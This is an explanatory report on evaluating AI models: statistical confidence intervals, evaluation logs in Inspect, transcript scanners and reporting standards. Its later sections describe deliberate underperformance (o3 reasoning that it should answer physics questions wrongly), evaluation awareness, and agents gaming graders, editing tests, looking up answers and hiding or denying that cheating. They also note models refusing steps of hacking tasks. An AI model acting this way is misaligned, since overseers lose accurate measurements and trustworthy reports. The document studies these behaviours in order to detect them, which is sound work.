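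The case for repeated runs is strong, at least for agents, because an agent with a 70% chance of completing a task has only about a 17% chance of completing it five times in a row. The evidence for the wider claim that reliability lags behind is weaker. Princeton University's researchers call their findings preliminary, and the newest models in the comment came out in late 2025. Not every test needs all of the researchers' measures. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can ever find a dangerous exploit may care more about its best attempt than its consistency.

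*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), by other researchers, keeps the four parts and adds two, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory.

### The civil-society comments

Eighteen civil-rights and civil-society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA)'s *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA tried out the draft guidance by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. Even a well-run test can miss discrimination if nobody considers it at that stage.

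The groups want NIST to ask for tests of two kinds of discrimination in high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. *Disparate treatment* would occur if a model recommended different houses to two buyers whose requests differed only in the buyer's race. *Disparate impact* concerns unequal outcomes, which can arise even when race isn't mentioned. The groups also want separate results for each protected class, since a model with 90% overall accuracy might be right for 95% of the majority but only 70% of a minority that makes up a fifth of users.

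Two of NFHA's lessons apply well beyond housing. People checking the raw data found invented answers and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. NFHA also recommends a plan for replacing the model used as a judge, because its provider might withdraw it, which would break the test. The new judge may mark more strictly or leniently, so the evaluator would also have to mark some old answers again before comparing scores. The letter gives no figures from the housing test, so readers can't tell how large the bias or the scoring errors were.

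Evaluation results increasingly influence insurance, regulatory compliance and third-party certification. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to take account of these uses and of readers without technical training.

### How far the draft meets the comments

The draft already contains parts of what the Princeton researchers and NFHA want:

| Request | In the draft | What the commenters still want |
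|---|---|---|
| Repeat each task | The number of trials is one of the settings | Repeated runs as a basic requirement |
| Vary prompts and conditions | Sensitivity analyses, and a note that many practices also apply to robustness | A systematic procedure for these variations |
| Record the model's confidence | Nothing, according to the Princeton researchers | Comparison of confidence with results |
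| Report severe failures | Measuring worst-case behaviour is an "emerging" practice | The range of severity as well as the average score |
| Test for discrimination | General advice on defining objectives | Explicit tests in high-stakes fields |
| Use other methods too | An acknowledgement that benchmarks can't meet every objective | Human review, red teaming and field tests in high-stakes fields |

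The Princeton requests would be fairly easy to add, since most build on something already in the draft. NFHA's requests would change the nature of the draft more, since the groups want NIST to "require" some tests and make others mandatory, and AI 800-2 is voluntary. NIST could still recommend discrimination tests, and the draft already lets evaluators choose discrimination as their construct.

In its July document, the Network asks for two of the same things: several trials per item and human checks on a sample of automated scores. It refers readers to the Princeton paper for agent tests but doesn't include the paper's reliability measures in its own procedure.

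NIST does not seem to have answered the comments publicly. When it opened the consultation, it said it did not plan to publish the feedback, so it may never reply to the comments point by point. Until a final version appears, evaluators who accept the objections have to add the repeated runs, reworded prompts or discrimination tests themselves.

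## Stating how uncertain a score is

Suppose one of the pharmacy's candidate models answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. It might get 78 or 88 right on another 100 questions of the same kind, and it might not get 83 again even on the same 100. If the evaluator reports only "83%", the pharmacy can't tell how much of the score is luck.

NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, according to ExecutiveGov. The draft's companion on statistics, AI 800-3, followed in February 2026.

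### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two measures that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the questions in the benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions that could have been included.

The pharmacy needs generalized accuracy because its customers will ask questions other than the 100 in the benchmark. Benchmark accuracy would be enough if those 100 covered every drug combination the chatbot has to know.

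Generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy need different intervals because they are subject to different random errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the random error in a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from variation in the model's answers to the same question. Both parts affect generalized accuracy, but only the second affects benchmark accuracy, since the questions are fixed.

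In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of success varies evenly across the questions, from 0% to 100%. The variance per question is then 1/12 from the choice of questions and 1/6 from changing answers. If the model answers every question K times, the second part falls to 1/(6K), but the first stays the same. For a benchmark of 100 such questions, this gives the following 95% margins, in percentage points:

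| Answers per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.0 | ±9.8 |
| 5 | ±3.6 | ±6.7 |
| 20 | ±1.8 | ±5.9 |
| No limit | 0 | ±5.7 |

Repeated answers are therefore a good way to measure benchmark accuracy, but after the first few, the pharmacy learns little more from them about accuracy on new questions.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove the noise with less computation. If the questions in his example are true-or-false, the model at zero temperature always gets half of them right and the other half wrong. The variance from changing answers disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions triples to 1/4. The total is therefore the same as before, and repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

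### Working out the interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the simplest formula is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error in the score. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in its statistics handbook, prefers the Wilson formula, which works for almost any p and n. At 95% confidence it is approximately:

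[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

For 83 correct answers out of 100, the square root is √(0.001411 + 0.000096) = 0.0388, and 1.96 times that is 0.0761. The lower limit is (0.8492 − 0.0761) ÷ 1.0384 = 74%, and the upper limit is (0.8492 + 0.0761) ÷ 1.0384 = 89%.

The second row of the next table uses the 49 questions left for the final score after the 200 were split three ways. The share of correct answers is almost the same, but the interval is wider because this row has half as many questions.

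| Correct answers | Simple formula | Wilson formula |
|---|---|---|
| 83 of 100 | 76% to 90% | 74% to 89% |
| 41 of 49 | 73% to 94% | 71% to 91% |
| 49 of 49 | 100% to 100% | 93% to 100% |

The simple formula's error is worst in the last row, since no test of 49 questions can prove that a model never fails. Smaller errors are more common. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson formula or a Bayesian method for small tests. Miller recommends the simple formula, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

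The problem also appears in government results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, gives the American model GPT-5.5 a score of "100.0 ± 0.0" on a mathematics benchmark with 30 problems. The Wilson interval for 30 out of 30 is 89% to 100%.

Readers also have to check what "±" means. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 ± 2.9 on 285 hacking challenges. The 2.9 matches one standard error, so the 95% interval extends almost twice as far in each direction, from about 34% to 45%.

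Both formulas assume one answer per question. If the model answers each of 100 questions five times, the evaluator should average the five answers to each question, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Treating the 500 answers as 500 separate questions could make the interval less than half as wide as it should be.

### Comparing two models, or a model with a threshold

Suppose the pharmacy's other candidate gets 87 of the 100 questions right. Its Wilson interval is 79% to 92%, and the first candidate's is 74% to 89%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which Canada's innovation department (ISED) wrote for a series by members of the Network, uses the same two scores as an example. It points out that their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think one model is better.

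Checking whether intervals overlap is a crude test, however. The intervals for scores of 80 and 91 also overlap, but those scores differ by enough to count as evidence. Calculating an interval for the difference itself is more accurate. For 83 and 87, the standard errors are 3.8 and 3.4 points, which combine to √(3.8² + 3.4²) = 5.0. The difference is therefore 4 ± 10 points, so the second model could be anywhere from 6 points worse to 14 points better.

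This calculation doesn't account for both models having answered the same questions. Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes some of the noise because models tend to find the same questions hard. But even then, the difference between an 83 and an 87 isn't statistically significant if each model answered each question once. The evidence for the higher-scoring model is strongest if it got the same 83 questions right, plus four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either one. All four would favour the same model 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time, well above the usual 5% limit for significance.

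If the true accuracies are 83% and 87%, an unpaired comparison would need about 1,250 questions per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In another of Miller's examples, pairing cuts the variance by a third. With the same reduction here, about 830 questions per model would be enough.

Scores near a safety threshold raise a similar problem. In the UK AISI paper *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers on a dangerous task and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. They argue for basing decisions on probabilities. For example, if a model solves 27 of 100 such tasks, the Wilson interval is 19% to 36%. A simple Bayesian calculation that treats all success rates as equally likely before the test gives about a 70% chance that the true rate is above 25%. The developer still has to decide how high that chance may be before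 it acts.

### Questions that come in groups

All the intervals so far treat the questions as independent. If the pharmacy's evaluator writes five questions about each of 20 leaflets, a model that misreads one leaflet may get all five wrong. The 100 questions then contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

When questions come in related groups, a standard correction multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ, usually between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results within a group are. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large, so 100 questions give a score about as precise as 56 independent questions would.

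The effect can be much larger. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals didn't get wider, so they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

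Software tasks from the same code repository were much less alike. When Qiu took 40 tasks from two repositories instead of choosing them at random, the standard deviation rose only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. An evaluator can estimate ρ from earlier results, as Qiu did. The evaluator should also report the number of groups as well as the number of questions.

### What a mixed model adds

A *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) works with the individual answers instead of an overall average. It has separate terms for how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is. The analysis has four steps:

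1. The evaluator collects the answers of several AI models to every question and marks each one right or wrong.
2. The evaluator sets up an equation in which the chance of a right answer depends on ability minus difficulty. A common form is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).
3. Software finds the values that best fit the answers. It treats the difficulties as a sample from a wider range, usually with the shape of a bell curve, and estimates how spread out they are.
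4. To estimate generalized accuracy, the software averages a model's chance of success over that whole range, including levels of difficulty that no question in the benchmark has.

For example, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 73% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 3. If these were the only difficulty levels and were equally common, the model's generalized accuracy would be about 63%.

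NIST's method can give narrower intervals because it uses every model's answers to estimate how difficult each question is. HiBayES, a related Bayesian method from UK AISI, also uses results from one group of questions to inform the estimates for similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results.

This approach requires more assumptions. The difficulties have to roughly follow the assumed curve, and the answers have to be independent after the statistical model accounts for ability and difficulty. In the simplest version, if one question is harder than another for one AI model, it has to be harder for all the others too. An evaluator can check some of these assumptions against the data.

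CAISI used this version, the simplest in a family of methods called item response theory, to compare 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro an overall ability of 800 ± 28, against 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5. But even within software engineering, GPT-5.5 led by 81% to 74% on one benchmark and by 78% to 44% on another. The ±28 margins describe only how precisely CAISI estimated overall ability, so a company that wants help with one kind of programming could easily misread them.

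The reliability of item response theory also depends on the number of AI models tested. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. The estimation methods that could handle large benchmarks sometimes gave unreliable rankings and item difficulties when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed. The pharmacy's evaluator has only two candidates and would do better to use the Wilson formula and a paired comparison.

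### NIST's study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and on 22 frontier models. They used three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

NIST's *New Report* compares the intervals for GPQA-Diamond. The different methods gave similar scores, but their intervals had different widths:

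| What the evaluator wants to know | Simple average over questions | Method using repeated answers | GLMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Much too wide | Valid and narrower | Not compared |
| Generalized accuracy | Valid but widest | Valid and narrower | Narrowest, with more assumptions |

Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An evaluator could therefore correctly conclude that one model is better on the benchmark's questions without having enough evidence that it is better at graduate-level science questions of this kind.

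The GLMM also showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are poor.

A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether a logical argument is valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly, but the questions varied more in difficulty than on the logic task. An evaluator with money for more tests should therefore spend more of it on new questions for the table task and on repeated answers for the logic task.

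### Errors that no interval covers

An interval covers only random error. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong for 8% of its questions, a perfect model will score about 92%. With 10,000 questions, the interval will be roughly 91.5% to 92.5%, which is narrow but excludes the model's true accuracy of 100%. A GLMM can help find these errors, since a question that looks unusually difficult may have a faulty key, but someone still has to read the question to check.

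Generalized accuracy also applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, so even a very narrow interval would not show how a model does on ordinary science questions.

Training on the test questions can raise a score without making it look less certain. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it performed more like a model released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its set in advance, so it didn't pick the tests for their results. The two sets also measure different skills, so the gap doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on test questions, but a confidence interval would not have revealed the gap.

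Weak elicitation has the opposite effect. For its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's standard errors on those tests were 0.8 to 1.4 points, so the choice of prompt changed the scores by several times the reported uncertainty.

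## Keeping and checking the logs of an evaluation

An evaluation log stores a test run's inputs, outputs, settings and scores. Evaluators can often use it to find wrong answer keys and weak prompts, which they can't detect from the final score or its confidence interval. The part of the log that covers one attempt at a task is called a transcript. Inspect, the evaluation software that UK AISI made open source in May 2024, automatically writes a log for every run.

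### From task to log

A test in Inspect is called a task and has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the questions, usually with a target answer for each. The *solver* is the procedure for getting an answer, which can range from a single prompt to an agent that uses tools in a loop. The *scorer* marks the answer, for example by matching it against the target or by using an LLM judge.

In the pharmacy's comparison of two models, the dataset would be the 49 questions the evaluator kept for the final score. The solver would send each question to a model with the chatbot's standing instructions, and the scorer would search the reply for the word "safe" or "unsafe".

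UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* describes every field in the log. A shortened, invented log for one of the pharmacy's models might look like this:

| Part of the log | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Success |
| Task | drug_pairs, version 1.0.1, 49 questions |
| Model | model-b |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; 5 attempts per question; run fails if more than 2% of attempts end in an error |
| Code version | Commit 4f2a9c1, with uncommitted changes |
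| Software version | inspect_ai 0.3.206 |
| Results | Accuracy 0.82; 244 of 245 attempts completed |
| Token use | 37,000 in, 49,000 out |
| Question 17, attempt 2: input | Can I take two cold remedies that both contain paracetamol? |
| Question 17, attempt 2: target | Unsafe |
| Question 17, attempt 2: output | No, you could take too much paracetamol. |
| Question 17, attempt 2: score | Incorrect, later changed to correct by a reviewer because the scorer had looked only for the word "unsafe" |
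| Question 31, attempt 4: error | Connection timed out |

A commit is a saved version of the code, which a reader can find by its identifier. For an agent, the log would also contain each tool call and its result, and any limit on time, tokens or cost that ended the attempt.

### What an outsider can reconstruct

With the full log, an outsider could recalculate the accuracy and its confidence interval, mark the answers with a different scorer, and check whether the wrong answers were refusals, formatting problems or real mistakes. The scorer seems to have marked a correct answer wrong on question 17 and may have done the same on other questions, so the outsider should check for this.

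The outsider could also export the settings to a file and rerun the test with it. But UK AISI's *Log Files* warns that retrying or rescoring a log runs code referenced in the log, so people should do this only with logs they trust.

The commit doesn't include the uncommitted changes, so nobody could recover the exact code from this log. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. An evaluator who expects a dispute can change a setting to keep them all.

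When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old score, the editor's name and any reason given. But users can also change the log in other ways and save it, so a log with no recorded edits may still contain altered scores. UK AISI's *inspect log* lists commands that exclude attempts from a finished log's results or score them as empty attempts. It helps to compare the number of scored attempts with the number planned.

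The most serious gap is usually the runs the outsider never sees. Inspect writes a log even when a run fails or someone stops it, but the evaluator decides which logs to hand over. An evaluator who tried 20 prompts on the final questions could share only the log with the best score, which would look just like the log of a single planned run. Preregistration helps because the outsider can compare the logs with the original plan.

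### How Inspect's log became a standard

Many of the organisations that test frontier models now use Inspect. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, METR has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect, and other government institutions have adopted it. Apollo Research switched from its own software to Inspect after a three-month trial, and CAISI ran its evaluations on Inspect. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made tests.

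Inspect's log format works as a standard because so many evaluators and tools use it, though no official body seems to have declared it one and the Network's guide recommends Singapore's Moonshot as well as Inspect. Transluce's *Inspect*, for example, explains how to load Inspect logs into Docent, a separate tool for analysing transcripts. An evaluator who keeps Inspect's default settings will record the model, the code version and every message, even if no guide asks for them.

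This kind of standard has two weaknesses. First, the format can change with the software. UK AISI's July 2024 list of fields included one for logging messages. The current list omits that field and includes histories of edits and of changes made during a run. A contract that asks for "Inspect logs" should therefore specify a version and any settings that differ from the defaults. Second, the software records what happened but not why. The pharmacy's log would not explain why the evaluator chose these questions or considered 82% good enough.

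UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook on 18 June 2026, to help others build the systems that a serious evaluation needs around Inspect. The playbook has five layers:

- *Evaluate* covers the testing software itself.
- *Isolate* covers running tests safely, with stronger containment for riskier work.
- *Connect* covers the link to model providers, including cost control and audits of calls.
- *Run* covers the researcher's machine, data and computing power.
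- *Scale* covers hosting the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The Connect layer may be the most useful for record keeping. If an organisation has its own record of calls to model providers, an auditor could compare it with the Inspect logs and find runs that the evaluator left out. UK AISI wrote the playbook for both single researchers and whole organisations, and describes it as a snapshot of its current practice. The pharmacy's evaluator could use Inspect and ignore most of the rest of the playbook.

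### Why evaluators read transcripts

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a pass or fail result doesn't show whether the score reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did anything dangerous during the task. They read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with reports from METR, UK AISI, CAISI and others.

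Some errors lowered scores. For instance, a scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other errors let poor work pass. In one study, half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

Kirgis and colleagues also examined the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark in which the Princeton researchers had found errors. They measured how often frontier agents succeeded in all five attempts at a task. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate this rate by nearly 50%. Several members of the team work for organisations that build log-analysis tools and so have an interest in the conclusion, but examples like these are hard to dismiss.

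### Seven steps for analysing logs

Reading every transcript by hand soon becomes impractical, since a single agent run can have thousands of steps. Staff from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations wrote a joint guide to doing part of the work automatically. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend the following order:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
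2. Put the logs in a database and deal with incomplete runs and private information.
3. Explore the logs, partly by reading transcripts.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a *scanner*, an automated method for finding these signs.
6. Check the scanner against correct labels, usually from people.
7. Use the results, for example to flag faulty tasks or compare models.

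Their worked example began with surprisingly low scores on a set of hacking puzzles. When the researchers read some of the transcripts, they found that models had refused key steps as too dangerous or given up halfway. Their first scanner searched for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" but missed refusals that used different words. They replaced it with a language model that sorted each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

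The guide recommends that the instructions for such a scanner define each category and give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. The scanner should explain its decision before giving a label and cite the relevant messages, so that a person can check them quickly. Long transcripts may need splitting, because language models tend to miss things in the middle of a long text. Some scanners in the worked example continued the hacking task instead of grading it, until the researchers clarified the instructions.

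The researchers used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that UK AISI developed with Meridian Labs. Others have since built on it. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool for very long transcripts that gives an account of what the agent did and links to the original messages. This saves reading time, but a reviewer still has to check some of the original messages because a language model may have labelled the activities wrongly.

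### Checking a scanner against people

Evaluators validate a scanner much as they validate an LLM judge, by comparing its labels with people's on a sample of transcripts. One careful person can label a simple fact, such as whether a tool call failed. For matters of judgement, such as how harmful an answer is, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several people. Ideally, these people don't know what result the researchers expect.

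The sample should include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, or nobody will know what it missed. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts and an agent cheated in 10 of them. The scanner flags 9 of those 10 and wrongly flags 20 of the other 990. Only 9 of the 29 flagged transcripts (31%) contain cheating, so a person has to read all 29.

Finding the missed case is harder. An evaluator who reads a random 100 of the 971 unflagged transcripts has only about a 10% chance of finding it. If none of the 100 contains cheating, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the scanner missed no more than about 27 cases. For rare behaviour, Dubois and colleagues suggest starting with a broader scanner, such as one that flags any use of the internet, and then reviewing what it finds.

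The researchers' own refusal scanner gave the right category for 99.0% of the validation transcripts, and its F1 score for detecting any refusal was 0.998. These figures probably slightly overstate how well it would do on new logs, because the researchers changed the definition of an indirect refusal after looking at the mistakes, then tested the scanner on the same validation set again. This is similar to tuning on the final questions, and using a fresh sample would avoid it.

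Dubois and colleagues also describe their validation unclearly. They name GPT-5 as the scanner model in one sentence and give results for Sonnet 4 in the next. They say the validation set is 25% of their data, but the 400 samples they report would be 32% of the 1,247 transcripts in their database. They list the right sample size for validation as an open question.

Evaluators who change a scanner's model have to validate the scanner again. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which follows the seven-step guide, uses one fixed scanner model to check whether various models' answers match their reasoning. This keeps the comparison consistent, although a scanner may still favour outputs from models similar to itself.

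### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. It matters because the model may behave differently than it would in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a transcript in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would lead to a penalty, so it should deliberately answer some wrongly.

The joint guide's example scanner reports whether the model showed awareness of being tested (yes, no or unsure), whether this appeared only in its reasoning, which details triggered this awareness, and what purpose the model attributed to the test. The details can point to a fault in the test. In AgentHarm, a benchmark for harmful agent behaviour, researchers noticed only later that error messages revealed a file path containing the word "benchmark".

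The percentage of transcripts labelled "aware" doesn't show whether awareness changed the result. Suppose the pharmacy's ordering agent mentions being tested in 12 of 60 runs. It succeeds in 11 of those 12 (92%) and in 36 of the other 48 (75%). Awareness may have improved its work, or the 12 runs may have contained easier orders. To find out, the evaluator could remove the detail that revealed the test and run the same orders again. The report should include both sets of results and the number of transcripts labelled "unsure".

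A low percentage is also weak evidence that a model didn't recognise the test. A scanner can find only what the model wrote and what was saved in the log, and some providers may not pass on all of a model's reasoning. Dubois and colleagues suggest comparing the rate in tests with the rate in real use, because a model may also mention tests when it isn't being tested. They list how best to detect evaluation awareness as an open question.

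### CAISI's search for cheating

In November 2025, CAISI published a study of cheating in its own past agent tests. NIST defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice, in a way that makes the measurement less valid. This definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a method in which three language models reviewed each transcript using a list of known kinds of cheating, information about the intended solution, and the original score. Each model rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

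CAISI found two kinds. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information about the answer that it shouldn't have, for example on the internet. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the real task. The rates are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed some cases:

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
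| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (known security flaws) | Caused the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The models differed greatly, which these averages don't show. According to CAISI, all five improper fixes on SWE-bench Verified came from OpenAI's o4-mini. Since each model attempted 498 tasks once, these fixes raised o4-mini's score by about one percentage point and left the other models' scores unchanged. That increase is smaller than the random error on a test of this size, roughly ±4 points, but random error can raise or lower a score, while cheating always raises it.

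The effect could be larger on CVE-Bench, where several models found loopholes in the same tasks. The benchmark has only 15 tasks, so a model that exploited a loophole in one of them on every run would gain 6.7 points. CAISI didn't publish corrected scores for each model, so readers can't tell whether any ranking would change.

Failed attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess an answer at least once, but no guess was right. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents changed the tests that would check their work, but this had no effect because the scoring system restores the tests before scoring.

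The cheating was partly due to how the tests were set up. CAISI had not told the models that they couldn't look up Cybench answers online, and some of its rules for CVE-Bench were too broad. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes writing clearer rules, taking coding tests offline and limiting internet access in cyber tests. CAISI had also allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified, but learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had not, so comparing its scores with theirs would have been slightly unfair.

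UK AISI tested newer models for cheating and reported in July 2026 that all of them attempted it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The two institutes used different tasks, and UK AISI counts out-of-scope actions, while CAISI's percentages cover only cheating that led to a successful solution. The newer results therefore don't necessarily mean that cheating has become more common since CAISI's study.

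UK AISI also found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. A scanner would therefore miss many cases if it read only the reasoning and not also the tool calls, their results and the rules of the task.

### The limits of a complete log

Sharing a complete log can be dangerous. The transcript of a cyber test may contain a working attack, and the pharmacy's log could include customers' records if the evaluator tested the finished chatbot. Logs also usually contain the target answers, so publishing them can spoil a private benchmark. When evaluators can't release every transcript, CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative set of tasks, or at least the settings and the method of review. An evaluator who removes private details should keep the original under restricted access, because the removed text may be needed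 to explain a score.

When a model runs on a provider's computers, the provider may withdraw it or change it without changing its name, and even a full log can't preserve the original. If the pharmacy repeats its test in six months and gets 74% instead of 82%, it can check the logs to see whether the questions and settings were the same, but it may not be able to tell whether the model has changed. In most cases Inspect records the provider's identifiers for requests and responses, so the evaluator can ask the provider about a particular answer. The evaluator can also still rescore the old answers.

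Kirgis and colleagues don't claim that log analysis is enough to make a test trustworthy. Even if a complete log of a pharmacology exam shows no cheating, the exam is only a proxy for how well the model would answer a pharmacy's customers.

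## Writing the evaluation report: what to disclose and what to withhold

Most people who rely on an evaluation read only the report, not the log, and the evaluator decides what goes into that report. The official guides are fairly detailed about which topics a report should cover, but much less detailed about how much to write on each one or how to set it out.

ISED, Canada's innovation department, recommends in its post for the Network's series that evaluators be as open as possible by default, in proportion to the system's risk. At a minimum, they should disclose the test's purpose and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and settings tested, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest.

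The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for more technical detail, such as rejected settings and full logs, but mostly asks evaluators to keep it in their own records. The records are meant to help others judge whether a test was fair, but the Network doesn't specify who should see them. An evaluator could follow most of this advice and publish little more than the purpose of the test, the score, its uncertainty and the model's reasoning effort.

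### The reporting fields compared

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report about benchmarks for chemical and biological misuse. It is unofficial, but it is the most detailed standard in the table below and a useful one to compare the official guides against.

"Expected" covers wording such as "should", "need to" and "must", while "suggested" covers milder wording such as "consider". The entries for AI 800-2 are based on published summaries and Princeton University's comment on the draft, so a dash in that column means only that these sources don't mention the field.

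| Field | AI 800-2 (draft) | Network | ISED | J-AISI's red-teaming guide | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expected | Expected ("should") | Expected ("should") | Expected, for each successful attack | Expected ("must"), with the threat |
| Construct | Expected | Expected ("should") | Expected ("crucial") | Expected, as risk and attack scenarios | Expected ("must") |
| Model version and settings | Expected | Expected ("should") | Expected ("need to") | Partly: starting conditions | Expected, with the exact version |
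| Safeguards on or off | – | Expected, with the reason | Only as a setting that could affect results | Partly: whether operators noticed the attack | Expected |
| Elicitation | – | Expected, with rejected settings | Partly: the prompts | Not applicable | Expected, in detail |
| Dataset | Expected | Expected, with any splits | Expected, in as much detail as is safe | Exact input of each successful attack | Expected, with the number of items |
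| Scoring | Expected, as part of the protocol | Expected ("should") | Expected ("should") | Expected: why an attack counted as a success | Expected, with quality checks |
| Uncertainty | Expected | Expected ("should") | Expected in "almost all" evaluations | Partly: number of attempts set in advance | Expected, with the number of runs |
| Limitations | Expected, as qualified claims | Expected ("should") | Expected ("at minimum") | Shown in the sample report | Expected, for relevance to the threat |
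| Conflicts of interest | – | Absent | Expected ("should") | Expected: testers independent of managers | Absent |
| Transcripts | Suggested ("emerging") | Expected, but only to keep | Absent | Expected, for successful attacks | One sample item and answer |
| Severity and remediation | Suggested: worst-case behaviour | Suggested: worst-case statistics | Absent | Expected | Expected for overall risk; remediation absent |

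The table leaves out IMDA's kit, whose three steps end with analyzing the results. It also has no row for how much time and access testers had, which the 2023 British paper and AI 800-1 both recommend disclosing.

The guides agree most on the purpose, the construct and the scoring. Surprisingly, the Network's column has no entry for conflicts of interest. The Network wrote for third-party evaluators and expects some of them to work for private firms, so readers have good reason to ask who paid for the test. Remediation appears only in the Japanese guide, probably because red teaming finds faults to fix, while a benchmark produces a score.

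ISED is especially precise about scoring. The report should include the judge's prompt and model version if an LLM marked the answers, or the markers' instructions if people did. The description of the dataset should give its languages and date, and say whether any answers change with time or place. For example, a model that correctly names the current Prime Minister of Canada can be marked wrong if the answer key is old.

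### What AI 800-2 asks for in a report

Practices 3.1 to 3.3 of NIST's draft cover analysis and reporting, with statistics in 3.1. As the Princeton comment quotes it, NIST warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions in which an agent works, even though both can change the score. An evaluator who tried only one prompt should therefore say so next to the confidence interval.

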